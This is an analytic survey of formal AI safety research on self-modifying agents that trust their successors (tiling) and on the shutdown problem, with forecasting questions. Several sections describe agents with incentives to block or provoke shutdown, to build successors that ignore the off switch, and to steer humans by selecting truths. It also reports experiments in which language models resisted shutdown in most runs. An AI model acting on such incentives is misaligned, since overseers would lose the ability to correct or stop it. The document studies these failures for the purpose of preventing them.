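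The drawback is that, by a variant of Löb's argument, every Tₙ proves that ZFC is inconsistent, which is false if the chain works as intended. The theories make sense only if the chain ends somewhere, so they prove that it does.

### The procrastination paradox

Such a false belief can have practical consequences. Suppose a group of agents must press a button once, on any day they like. Each day a new agent takes over, and it presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will. The agent on day n uses Tₙ and reasons that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or have a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that a later one will. Because it trusts Tₙ₊₁, it concludes that somebody will press the button later in either case, so it does nothing. Every agent reasons this way, so nobody ever presses the button.

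All the agents followed their rule and used consistent theories, but each proved something false. Consistency doesn't prevent this, because no finite number of days without a press refutes the claim that some agent will eventually press the button. But in the descending chain, the last agent has no successor to rely on, so it has to press the button itself.

Limiting the trust to claims that a single counterexample would refute, such as "M′ never opens the valve", avoids the paradox. A consistent theory that includes Peano arithmetic can't prove a false claim of this sort, because it would also prove the counterexample. With this limit, the theories Tₙ no longer prove that ZFC is inconsistent. A deadline also turns a duty into such a claim. If somebody has to press the button by day 100, the agent on day 100 can't pass the task on.

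An endless chain of agents is therefore possible for prohibitions and for duties with deadlines. But the chain requires a world simple enough for S to describe exactly, and each agent can approve only a successor that uses the next theory in the sequence, not an exact copy of itself.

### Weaver's notion of assertibility

Even an assistant that only looks for proofs causes difficulties. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a case in which M asks M′ to report whenever it has proved that some action is safe. M learns from the report only that a proof exists, so it still has to go through the proof line by line, although it already knows the outcome. M may even have a short argument that a proof exists when the proof is too long to write down.

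Weaver shows that the problem remains even if we let □A license every action that A licenses. M might prove "A or □A" without being able to prove either half. Or it might prove that S proves A(n) for every n, without being able to prove the general statement "for every n, A(n)". Either proof ought to be a good enough reason to act, but neither gives M a licence.

Weaver adds a predicate meaning "there is a perfect rational justification for asserting this sentence". From A, one may infer that A is assertible, but there is no axiom that whatever is assertible is true, because it would lead to a contradiction through the sentence "this sentence is not assertible". For statements about assertibility, Weaver also gives up the classical principle that every statement is either true or false. The enlarged theory then proves that all its own theorems are assertible, and Weaver lets agents act on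 "A is assertible" whenever they could act on A. This solves all the problems with the assistant.

Weaver proves that if the original theory S is sound, the enlarged theory never proves a false sentence of arithmetic. Nor does it prove that such a sentence is assertible, or that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on to any depth. Consistency of S is not enough. Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is consistent, but its enlarged version proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

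The drawback is that the agent never proves that its assertible conclusions are true. The licensing rule permits the agent to act on these conclusions anyway, so whoever writes the rule has to supply the trust in them that the agent lacks.

Approving a successor that acts for itself is harder, because M has to approve all the successor's judgements at once. Weaver requires the first agent to prove that its goal is assertible to degree κ₁, the second to degree κ₂, and so on, where "degree" is the number of times "it is assertible that" appears. Each κᵢ is one greater than the next. Handing over to the second agent adds one "it is assertible that" to the first agent's proof, which makes up the difference between κ₂ and κ₁.

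No sequence of ordinary natural numbers can decrease by one forever. Weaver therefore leaves the κᵢ as unspecified constants, which causes no contradiction because any single proof uses only finitely many of them. He calls the construction nonstandard and thinks any solution to the problem as posed will probably have to be. The construction also allows procrastination. Suppose each agent could reach the goal by brute force, so that its predecessor knows it will act in some way. Every agent may then activate the next one instead of using brute force, and the goal may never be reached.

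### Dropping one of the conditions

Löb's theorem follows from (a), (b), (c) and the self-referential sentence, so one could try to avoid the theorem by dropping one of them. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, reads □ as "the agent believes" or "the agent knows". Fact (c) then becomes positive introspection, the principle that whoever believes something also believes that they believe it. The standard logics of belief include this principle and assume that beliefs are consistent. Ahrenbach shows that, under these assumptions, an agent that can reason about self-referential sentences ends up believing a contradiction.

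He proposes two logics without positive introspection. In the first, an agent believes φ only if its beliefs allow for the possibility that it knows φ. The second has a slightly weaker condition. Löb's theorem doesn't follow in either logic.

However, both logics keep the principle that whatever an agent knows is true, which leads to an older problem, the paradox of the knower. Consider the sentence "I do not know this sentence". If the agent knew it, it would be true, so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent doesn't know it, which is what the sentence says. The agent can follow this argument, so it comes to know the sentence after all. The argument doesn't use positive introspection, so the logics are still vulnerable to self-reference even though they are safe from Löb's theorem.

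They also don't give M what it needs. If an agent believed in advance that all its beliefs were true, the sentence "I do not believe this sentence" would lead it to contradictory beliefs in a similar way. An agent whose beliefs are the theorems of S can't choose to give up (c), because S can always check a proof. Ahrenbach doesn't discuss agents that build successors.

### Trusting one's future credences

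Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning. The best-known positive result is a theorem by Garrabrant and colleagues about logical inductors, reasoners whose credences satisfy the logical induction criterion. Let Pₙ(φ) be the credence in φ on day n, let Eₙ be the corresponding expected value, and let m be a later day. Roughly, for every probability p,

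Eₙ[φ · 1(Pₘ(φ) > p)] ≥ p · Eₙ[1(Pₘ(φ) > p)] − (an error that tends to 0 as n grows)

where φ counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and 1(…) is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. In other words, if the reasoner supposes that its later credence in φ will be above p, its present credence in φ on that supposition is at least about p.

For example, a reasoner might give a conjecture a credence of 0.6 and expect that after a year's work its credence will be 0.9 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3. Its credence today, conditional on ending the year at 0.9, should be 0.9. If it repeatedly gave only 0.7 in such cases, a trader could buy at 0.7, sell later at 0.9, and make an unlimited profit.

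The exact theorem replaces the sharp threshold at p with a gradual one. With a sharp threshold, sentences that refer to their own credence would cause problems similar to those caused by traders whose orders change abruptly.

An agent can have this kind of trust without proving that the later credences are correct or predicting them. But the trust holds only in the limit, so it guarantees nothing about a decision to build a successor on a particular day. It also has little bearing on actions that the agent never takes. Bets about the consequences of an action are cancelled if the action doesn't happen, so traders can't profit from them, and the agent's beliefs about those consequences can stay arbitrary.

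An agent may also trust its future beliefs completely and still disapprove of its future choices. In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, provided that the agent would have paid the $10 after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. After heads, paying costs $10 and gains nothing. An agent that updates on the coin will therefore refuse, and its earlier self, knowing this, would gladly rewrite it. The two selves don't disagree about any fact. The earlier self is evaluating a policy over both outcomes, while the later self is evaluating only the payment after heads, so more accurate credences won't remove the conflict.

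### Tiling for agents that choose as if in advance

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids this conflict. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before making any observations. In UDT 1.1, the agent chooses a policy, which specifies an action for every possible observation. Demski and colleagues show that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if the world is "fair", meaning that payoffs depend on what an agent does and not on how its program works. In a fair world, every policy that involves self-modification has an equally good alternative that produces the same behaviour without it.

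The proof is only a few lines long and, as Demski and colleagues admit, not very satisfying. A single calculation fixes all the agent's choices, so there is no later decision-maker for it to trust. UDT 1.0 is more realistic because it works out each action separately, but its choices may be uncoordinated. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, knowing each time which attempt it is. It gets $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice, and nothing for a mixture. If it believes it will choose green at the other attempt with probability q, the expected payoff is $10q for green and $5(1 − q) for red. If q is below 1/3, it chooses red both times and would prefer to be modified to press green.

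Their main theorem therefore assumes that such coordination problems don't arise, and it makes four other assumptions. The agent knows that its later choices will follow UDT 1.0, but it doesn't have to know what it will choose. Each self-modification can change the response to only one observation and always works as intended. A further assumption, "Faith in Joint Argmax", requires the agent to value whatever action it will later select at least as highly as the best available one. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

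The probability distribution is the most troublesome part. By the ordinary rules of probability, a reasoner gives every mathematical fact probability 1, including the results of its own calculations. Once it knows its prior and its decision rule, it is certain which action it will take, so all other actions have probability 0 and their expected utilities are undefined. The theorem requires a reasoner that is uncertain about its own calculations.

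A logical inductor learns by calculating, but its early credences can be almost anything, so following the commitments it would have made on day 1 would be a bad idea. Demski and colleagues suggest that UDT should behave as though it had updated whenever that helps. In a variant of counterfactual mugging, the coin has an unknown bias and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those same tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. Nobody has yet worked out how to apply this to an agent that learns by calculating, since it isn't clear what should count as an observation. Demski and colleagues conjecture that "some version" of a few extra conditions on the credences would allow UDT 1.0 to tile, but they don't say which version.

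Progress since then has been modest. Demski's *Understanding Trust project update* (2026) describes a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. In that paper, self-modification is no longer a special kind of action that always works, and every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's calculations. In *Coherent Care*, Demski writes that he has found it hard to settle on an achievable next step. According to his MATS mentor profile, *Abram Demski*, he now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory and instead asks when one logical inductor, representing human science and philosophy, should trust another that represents progress in AI.

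*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an undated manuscript with no named author, claims more. It first shows that if Faith in Joint Argmax holds only up to an error ε, the preference for self-modification is at most ε. This step is straightforward and looks correct. The manuscript then argues that an agent that faces the same choices repeatedly can learn their values, so that the error tends to zero on average. But an error that averages to zero still allows rare disasters. An agent that approved a terrible modification on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would satisfy the condition, even though a single such modification might be irreversible.

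| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| S proves "if □φ, then φ" only if it proves φ | theorem |
| If ZFC is consistent, an endless chain of theories exists in which each trusts the next about prohibitions | theorem |
| In the limit, a logical inductor trusts its later credences | theorem |
| Under five assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself | theorem with a sketched proof |
| Weaver's safety result extends from arithmetic to ZFC, if certain very large infinite sets exist | nearly exact conjecture |
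| A logical inductor can use a version of UDT 1.0 that tiles | definition missing |
| Conditions under which one inductor should trust another | definition missing |

### Systems that don't choose successors by proof

One can object that no trained AI system approves its successors by proving theorems about them. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues) describes coding agents that edit their own code and mostly keep the changes that raise their score on programming benchmarks. Löb's theorem doesn't hinder such a system. Developers could also keep the learning algorithm fixed and improve only what it learns, so the system never has to approve a new way of reasoning.

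Defenders of the research reply that proof is only the strictest case of the general problem of trusting a system whose actions one can't predict. Testing doesn't solve this problem. Wang and colleagues themselves find a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further self-improvement. Small risks also add up. If each of 1,000 successive modifications has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of destroying a safety property, the property has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all. According to *Seeking Collaborators*, an outline of the research programme, people could also use sufficiently realistic tiling theorems to judge when to trust an AI system.

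The reply shows that the problem is real, but not that these theorems will help solve it. Developers cannot currently check any of the theorems' assumptions in a neural network. The theorems are more useful for testing decision theories, since a theory that recommends replacing itself is defective even if no one builds an agent that follows it.

### A forecast about tiling

The conjecture by Demski and colleagues is too loose to score, so a forecaster has to fix a version of it. The pieces for a proof partly exist, and AI systems now help with such work. On the other hand, few people work on the question, and the most active of them has turned to a different one. A probability of about 0.15 seems reasonable for the following:

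By 31 December 2029, will someone publish a tiling theorem for an explicitly described, computable agent whose credences satisfy the logical induction criterion of 2016? The agent faces an endless series of decisions, and each day it can also bind itself, without penalty, to a particular action on one later day. It must choose by expected utility under its present or earlier credences, except in experiments whose frequency tends to zero. The theorem must show that, for every δ > 0, there are only finitely many days on which the agent expects to gain more than δ by binding itself instead of staying free. It must cover a class of decision problems that includes the two-button problem and counterfactual mugging, each repeated endlessly with the payoffs above. In all but finitely many rounds without experiments, the agent must press green twice in the first problem and pay after heads in the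 second. Any assumption the proof makes about the agent's credences must follow from the agent's algorithm. The question resolves "yes" if the proof appears in a refereed venue, or if a proof checker accepts it and two researchers who did not work on it confirm that the formal statement meets these conditions. Otherwise, it resolves "no" at the deadline.

A "yes" would still allow any number of mistakes before some unknown day, and the first successor might be the one that matters. The question covers only commitments to single actions, not successors with a new architecture or a different way of describing the world. It also doesn't cover the agent's goals. An agent with a harmful goal could tile perfectly, and one that accepts shutdown might still build successors that don't accept it.

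## Whether a utility function can make an agent accept shutdown

An agent could keep its goals intact through a thousand self-modifications and still resist anyone who tried to switch it off. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction or shutdown and doesn't work to prevent or provoke it. For their model of an agent with a shutdown button, Soares and colleagues set five conditions on the agent's utility function U:

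1. If somebody presses the button, U must give the agent a reason to shut down.
2. U must not give it a reason to prevent a press.
3. U must not give it a reason to press the button itself or to make somebody else press it.
4. U must give it a reason to build successors and sub-agents only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent should maximise the task utility that the programmers wrote down.

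At least two researchers have since claimed to meet all five conditions, while others have proved that certain kinds of agent will interfere with the shutdown button. These results don't contradict each other, because they use different models and interpret the conditions differently.

### Compensation for shutdown

Suppose an agent expects a utility of 10 if it keeps running and 0 if it shuts down. It will accept a small loss to block the shutdown button. If the programmers raise the utility of shutdown to 10, the agent no longer has a reason to block the button. If they raise it to 20, the agent gains by getting the button pressed. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might deliberately cause harm so that people switch it off.

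A fixed payment of 10 works only as long as the agent's prospects stay the same. If it wins a lottery and now expects 100 from running on, it will block the button again. Stuart Armstrong's technique of utility indifference therefore recalculates the payment. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent receives the following amount after a press, on top of its utility for shutting down:

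f(a) = E[task utility | no press; a] − E[shutdown utility | press; a]

Here a is the agent's first action. The correction term doesn't depend on what the agent does after a press, so it doesn't weaken the reason to shut down. Before a press, the expected utility of a is E[task utility | no press; a], whether or not somebody later presses the button, so the agent won't give up any task utility to change the probability of a press.

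An agent that is indifferent to whether its shutdown button is pressed won't give up any utility to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software for construction machines. Software that ignores the button gives a task utility of 10, and software that obeys it gives 9.99 because it takes slightly longer to write. After a press, the shutdown utility is 0 if the machines stop and −1,000 if they don't, plus a correction that makes a press worth as much to the agent as no press. With the disobedient software, the correction is 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, so the agent's total after a press is still 10. With the obedient software, the total is 9.99. The agent therefore writes the disobedient software, and a larger penalty would only increase the correction. It would also take the button apart if it could gain 0.01 by using the wires. According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's own version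 of the indifference method avoids the problem with successor systems, such as these machines, but makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, so it accepts bad gambles.

The version above has a similar defect. Suppose the task utility is 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, its expected utility given no press is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so that expectation rises to 10 and the agent builds the arm. It would even prefer a one-in-a-million chance of 11 to a certain 10 if it could arrange for the button to be pressed in every other case. Although the agent is indifferent to how likely a press is, it has a strong preference about when one happens, which violates conditions 2 and 3.

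Soares and colleagues think that counterfactual reasoning might solve this problem. For example, the agent could value each action as if the button were disconnected, which would make the arm useless. They think the problem with successors is harder. Until somebody presses the button, the compensated agent acts exactly like a task maximiser, which always takes the extra 0.01. If condition 5 requires this, it contradicts condition 4 whenever obeying makes the agent do any worse at its task.

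### Agents that learn what people want

Another approach is to leave the agent uncertain about its goal. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that such an agent has a reason to obey a shutdown instruction, because the instruction is evidence that carrying on would be bad. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can remove this reason.

In Carey's games, the agent can take a safe action worth 1 to the human or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10 per cent chance that the programmers have made a sign error, so that the agent values the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the agent prefers the risky action whatever it learns about θ. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5 per cent of cases, which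 contributes −2.5 to the human's average payoff. The other cases can contribute at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the average is negative whatever instructions the human gives.

Carey then tries the obvious repairs:

- A shutdown option alone doesn't help, because the faulty agent ignores the instruction (condition 1).
- Hard-coded obedience works if the agent can't avoid the situations in which the button functions. The human can then earn 0.9 on average. If there is a way around those situations, the faulty agent takes it (conditions 2 and 4).
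- A large reward for shutdown makes even the correctly programmed agent switch itself off (condition 3).
- A simple form of utility indifference works if the detour around the button costs the agent a trivial amount, and fails if the detour earns a trivial amount.

Making the agent perfectly indifferent to shutdown wouldn't solve the problem either, because indifference often leaves its choice undefined. The agent could let people break the ties, but if it were always indifferent to shutdown, it would have to defer to them all the time.

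These games are counterexamples to a particular guarantee and don't prove that corrigible agents are impossible. They show that the theorems about value learning hold only if the agent has the right prior and the right form of the reward function. People need a shutdown button most when the programmers have made a mistake, so Carey would prefer a design that relies only on one small, verified component.

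### A safety layer that protects itself

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) uses a simulated car factory to illustrate the incentive to interfere. In each time step, the agent can build ten petrol cars or ten electric cars. A petrol car earns 2 until people press a button to end petrol production, and −2 afterwards. An electric car always earns 1. The agent can instead build nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby for the button to be pressed earlier or later.

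An ordinary agent lobbies to delay the button press, then switches to electric cars once people press it. Raising the post-press reward for electric cars to 2 stops the lobbying. The agent still lobbies for a later press at 1.5, and it lobbies for an earlier one at 2.5. Holtman, following Armstrong, has the agent calculate the right balance itself when the button is pressed.

Holtman claims to prove that the resulting safety layer meets all five conditions, and a sixth, in a large class of "non-hostile" universes. The agents also have an incentive, which Soares and colleagues' agent lacked, to protect the key parts of the layer. In a hostile universe, other forces may be strong enough to break the layer. The simulated agent can predict its universe perfectly, so the simulations don't test the kind of mistake that Carey studied.

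If obedience sometimes reduces task utility, a proof that covers all five conditions can't require the agent to act exactly like a task maximiser before a press. Holtman must therefore read at least one condition more loosely than the strict version above. The conditions may also be too weak, because the second version of Holtman's paper mentions an agent that provably satisfies all of them and is still less corrigible than people would want.

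### Giving up complete preferences

Elliott Thornley starts from general principles about preferences instead of a particular utility function. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates one of his theorems. An agent can prevent a press, leave the button alone, or press it, where preventing lowers the probability of a press and pressing raises it. Thornley makes six assumptions:

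- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better of two prospects.
- It doesn't care if probability moves between prospects to which it is indifferent.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices.
- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens as a result.

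Under these assumptions, an agent reliably prevents the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers its prospects with the button unpressed, and reliably presses the button itself if it prefers its prospects with the button pressed.

An agent has complete preferences if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Such an agent leaves the shutdown button alone only if it is exactly indifferent to a press, and a small improvement to either outcome breaks that indifference. If continuing to run is exactly as good as shutdown, then continuing to run with one cent more is better. Thornley proposes agents that lack a preference between some options and still lack one after either option improves slightly. For example, someone who can't rank a career in law against one in medicine may still be unable to after the law firm offers another $100. No utility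 function can describe such preferences, because it gives each option a number and any two numbers can be compared, so Thornley gives up on finding a suitable U.

Thorstad describes experiments by Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others, who trained agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. The agents collected coins in small grid worlds and could press a button to postpone the end of the game. They were supposed to choose the length of the game at random and collect as many coins as possible in that time, and they came close to doing both.

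Thorstad objects that this can make agents much less useful. Suppose a short game offers 1 coin and a long one 99. An agent that chooses each length half the time collects 50 coins on average, while an ordinary agent collects 99. Both get the maximum usefulness score in these experiments, because the score compares an agent only with the best possible result for each length. One can reply that a loss of this kind is necessary if an agent is not to try to prolong its life. But an agent that chooses at random still postpones the end of the game half the time, and having no preference about its lifespan gives it no reason to repair the shutdown button or build obedient successors.

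### Five goals in order of importance

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, returns to numerical utilities but splits them into five "heads".

| Head | Score per round | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for human approval | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off | 7 |
| Keeping the off switch usable | 0, or down to −1 | 5 |
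| Telling the truth | +1 or −1 | 4 |
| Having little impact on other goals | 0, or down to −1 | 3 |
| The task | between −1 and +1 | 1 |

The example weights satisfy Nayebi's requirements if the impact score is always 0 or −1. No gain on the task can then make up for a failure on a more important head.

Nayebi's first theorem concerns a one-round game where the human and the agent each see only part of the situation. The agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for the human to answer "on" or "off". Nayebi proves that under the best policy, the agent always waits, leaves the switch usable, tells the truth, has as little impact as possible and otherwise pursues the task. The theorem is supposed to cover conditions 1, 2, 3 and 5.

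The theorem is fairly unsurprising, because an agent will wait if waiting earns it more than everything else combined could. If the human answers "off", the rules of the game end the agent's activity, so the agent never decides whether to obey. The agent can also choose which true message to send, and in the proof it picks the one that leads to the highest expected task utility, given how the human will respond. If the task utility is wrong, this gives the agent a reason to steer the human's decision by choosing which truths to tell. Nayebi expects the low-impact head to block misleading messages, but that depends on which effects the head measures.

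Another theorem covers many rounds and agents that create copies of themselves. It assumes that every copy inherits the five heads, so condition 4 holds by definition, without the agent having to choose obedient successors over disobedient ones.

The theorem also requires the agent to discount future rewards heavily. Three safety margins must each exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, where γ is the discount factor and the task weight is scaled by the largest possible task score. One margin is always smaller than the fourth weight, while the required order and gaps make the sum more than 4.5 times that weight. The requirement can therefore hold only if γ is below 0.1, which means a reward in the next round counts for less than a tenth of a reward now. Nayebi's appendix gives a limit of 1/3 in the most favourable case, but that limit doesn't account for the fact that raising one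 weight forces up the weights above it. Nayebi also suggests capping the rewards for agents with a higher γ, but a uniform cap shrinks the margins as well, so it can't help once γ reaches 1/2.

If the agent learns the heads imperfectly, the bound on the probability of failure grows with every round. At γ = 0.1, the bound for ten rounds is more than a billion times the learning error.

These limits matter because rewarding deference can give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown. Suppose the heads all score 0 after shutdown, γ is 0.9, and the agent expects the human to say "off". With the example weights, the agent gets at most 7 + 4 + 1 = 12 by waiting. If it instead disables the switch permanently, it gets at least −20 in this round. But it can then get at least 7 + 4 − 1 = 10 in each later round by waiting and telling the truth, for a discounted total of almost 90 over a long horizon. Scoring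 deference as 0 and disobedience as −2 would remove this particular incentive if the weights are large enough for the chosen γ.

Nayebi also presents a proposition that no single reward function can satisfy the five conditions in environments where shutdown earns 0 forever, catastrophes earn a positive reward, and the agent can tamper with its rewards so that it permanently gets more than twice the honest maximum. These assumptions rule out compensation for shutdown. The five heads wouldn't help a patient agent in such an environment either, since their weighted sum is also a single number. They work in the off-switch game because the agent has no such opportunity to tamper there.

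The February 2026 workshop version of Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* claims to be the "first complete formal solution" in the off-switch game. It adds a penalty for changing the agent's values, as part of the low-impact head, and acknowledges that the results are not a ready-to-use solution for current language models.

### What is undecidable

Nayebi proves that no algorithm can determine, for every agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program, one can build an agent that runs it and violates corrigibility if the program stops. An algorithm that could determine whether each such agent will violate corrigibility could therefore determine whether each program stops, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do that for all programs.

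The result still allows a proof that a particular agent is corrigible. It matters for condition 4 because an agent that can write arbitrary programs has no general method for telling the obedient ones from the rest. The agent could restrict itself to building successors that it can prove obedient, but it would then have to reject some harmless ones, and it might run into the obstacle from Löb's theorem.

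Nayebi then claims that the problem becomes easy over a limited number of steps, in that a randomised algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the probability of a violation is exactly zero. The algorithm in the proof runs the agent many times and accepts it if the estimated frequency of violations is below a quarter, so it would usually accept an agent that misbehaves one time in ten.

The claim is unproved and probably false. Consider an agent that guesses a solution to a large Sudoku at random and misbehaves only if the guess is correct. Its probability of misbehaving is zero exactly when the puzzle has no solution. If Nayebi's algorithm could detect whether that probability is zero, it could efficiently solve every problem in NP, which most complexity theorists consider impossible. At best, repeated runs can distinguish agents that never misbehave from agents that often do.

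### Which conditions each construction meets

| Construction | Model | Conditions | Does the agent keep obedience through self-modification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation, 2015 version | three steps | 1 and a strict form of 5; 2 and 3 only in part | No, it pays nothing for obedient successors |
| Value learning | repeated game, possible sign error | 1 to 4 can all fail | No |
| Self-protecting safety layer | "non-hostile" universes | all five claimed | Claimed |
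| No preference between lengths | small grid worlds | aims at 2 and 3; 5 only for a given length | Not covered |
| Five heads, one round | off-switch game | 1, 2, 3 and 5 claimed | Not covered |
| Five heads, many rounds | off-switch game, γ below 0.1 | all five claimed | Copies inherit the heads by definition |

Holtman has the strongest claim to answering the original question, but he reads the conditions more loosely, and his result holds in universes where nothing overpowers the safety layer. None of these results shows that a trained agent would choose to stay corrigible when it can write any successor and its model of the world may be wrong.

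### Changing the conditions

Thorstad thinks the original conditions are the wrong ones for arguments about existential risk. When an agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, he requires it to shut down on request and not to prevent such requests. Otherwise, it should pursue its goals competently. He includes no condition about successors. He also drops the ban on causing shutdown, because he doesn't assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage people to stop it before a disaster.

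Thorstad objects that Thornley's theorem concerns what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when told to. A request to shut down can likewise change what an agent prefers, because it is evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic. He also argues that an agent that cares about people's wishes will distinguish complying with a request from tampering with the button after receiving one, so Thornley's sixth assumption fails.

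This only helps if the agent draws the right conclusion from the request. Carey's faulty agent also receives the instruction, but it carries on because every possibility it considers favours carrying on. Thorstad replies that an imperfectly aligned agent is very different from one that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning, and that those who expect agents of the second kind have to argue for that expectation.

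The experiments he discusses don't settle the question. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3, 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them to comply and explaining how. These models date from 2025, and none of the tasks involved serious harm.

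Other researchers have changed the conditions. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) discusses agents whose goal is to be shut down, which reverses condition 3. If such an agent escapes human control and reaches its own off switch, it shuts itself down. The danger, which Soares and colleagues described, is that the agent does harm so that people will shut it down. Arbital's *Utility indifference* poses a "switch problem" with only three conditions. The AI must change from one utility function to another when somebody presses a button, it must want to preserve this mechanism even if it can modify itself, and it must neither prevent nor cause a press. Arbital lists the switch problem as open, but a solution would still depend on already having a satisfactory utility function for shutdown.

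### Two exact versions with opposite answers

If a utility function may depend on an agent's whole history, it is trivial to define one that makes the agent accept shutdown. The function can give 1 to every history in which the agent does what the programmers want and 0 to all others, so an agent that maximises it will do what they want. The problem becomes interesting only when researchers restrict the function or require several properties that may conflict, and they have done this in incompatible ways.

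For example, suppose the agent in the three-step model observes only whether somebody pressed the button. After every first action, the probability of a press is strictly between 0 and 1. Let v(a) be the highest task utility the agent can reach after first action a if nobody presses the button. A first action is "leaky" if it creates a machine that ignores the button. Each model has at least one first action that isn't leaky.

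*Version A: In every such model, some utility function makes the agent shut down after a press, pursue its task if there is no press, never take a leaky action, and always take a first action with the highest v(a).*

*Version B: The same, except that the agent takes a first action with the highest v(a) among those that aren't leaky.*

In both versions, the agent's first choice doesn't depend on the probability that the button is pressed, which is one way to read conditions 2 and 3. The versions differ only in whether condition 4 takes priority over condition 5.

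Version A is false. If a leaky action is worth 10 and the only other action is worth 9.99, the agent can't both avoid the leaky action and take the most valuable one.

Version B is true, as the following utility function shows. After a press, the agent gets v(a) for shutting down and v(a) − 1 for anything else. If there is no press, it gets its task utility. Whether or not there is a press, a leaky first action incurs a penalty M, which is larger than the difference between the highest and lowest v(a). An action that isn't leaky then has an expected utility of v(a) whatever the probability of a press, and every leaky action has a lower expected utility than every action that isn't leaky.

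A forecaster who knows both proofs should give Version A a credence of 0 and Version B a credence of 1. If the same forecaster gives 0.7 to "a utility function can satisfy the five conditions", the 0.7 is the probability that the judge will choose Version B, not a credence in any mathematical claim. The forecaster's score would then depend on the judge's choice and not on any knowledge of agents.

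A forecasting question written in 2015 about whether anyone would meet the five conditions could have resolved "yes" in 2019 if the judge had accepted Holtman's proof. Under the strict reading of condition 5, it would have resolved "no" immediately, because Soares and colleagues had already described the conflict.

Both versions leave out the hard part of the problem. In Version B, the designer has a complete list of the leaky actions, but no algorithm can produce such a list for arbitrary programs. The penalty M also determines how much task utility the agent will give up to stay obedient. With M = 100, it will give up one unit to reduce the risk of a leak by one percentage point. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent told to preserve shutdown no matter what might use its resources to check endlessly that it could still shut down. The people who build the agent have to decide how much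 obedience is worth, since no theorem can settle that.

### A forecast about the question itself

There is no single formal conjecture here to forecast, but one can forecast whether researchers will agree on one. Each construction above came with its own model or its own reading of the conditions, and this has gone on for more than a decade. On the other hand, a precise open problem would now attract AI systems as well as people. A probability of about 0.15 seems reasonable for the following question, in which a proof and a refutation count equally:

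By 31 December 2029, will someone prove or refute a formal statement of the shutdown problem that other researchers had published as an open problem? The statement must define its model completely. It must require the agent to shut down when asked, not to prevent or provoke such requests, and to build only successors that do the same. The agent must be able to choose its successors' programs without being given a list of which ones are obedient, and the statement must specify how much task utility the agent may lose to stay obedient. The publication that poses the problem and the one that settles it must not share an author. The question resolves "yes" if the proof or refutation appears in a refereed venue, or if a proof checker accepts it and someone who wrote the original statement confirms that the formal version matches. Otherwise, it resolves "no" at the deadline.

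## How well unproved mathematical claims can be forecast

Most people who assign a probability to an open conjecture rely on intuition and have no track record. Yoshua Bengio, scientific director of the nonprofit LawZero, hopes that his proposed predictor, Scientist AI, can do better. LawZero published a formal safety argument for it on 2 July 2026. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists AI safety research among the fields Scientist AI should speed up. Alignment researchers might then ask it how likely a tiling theorem is to be true before anyone has tried to prove it.

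### How Scientist AI would arrive at a credence

The core of the design is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and a context and returns a probability. Bengio and colleagues want this probability to approximate a Bayesian posterior. In principle, computing that posterior means starting with all the causal models of the world that could be written as programs, giving shorter programs more weight, and then reweighting them by how well they explain a fixed dataset.

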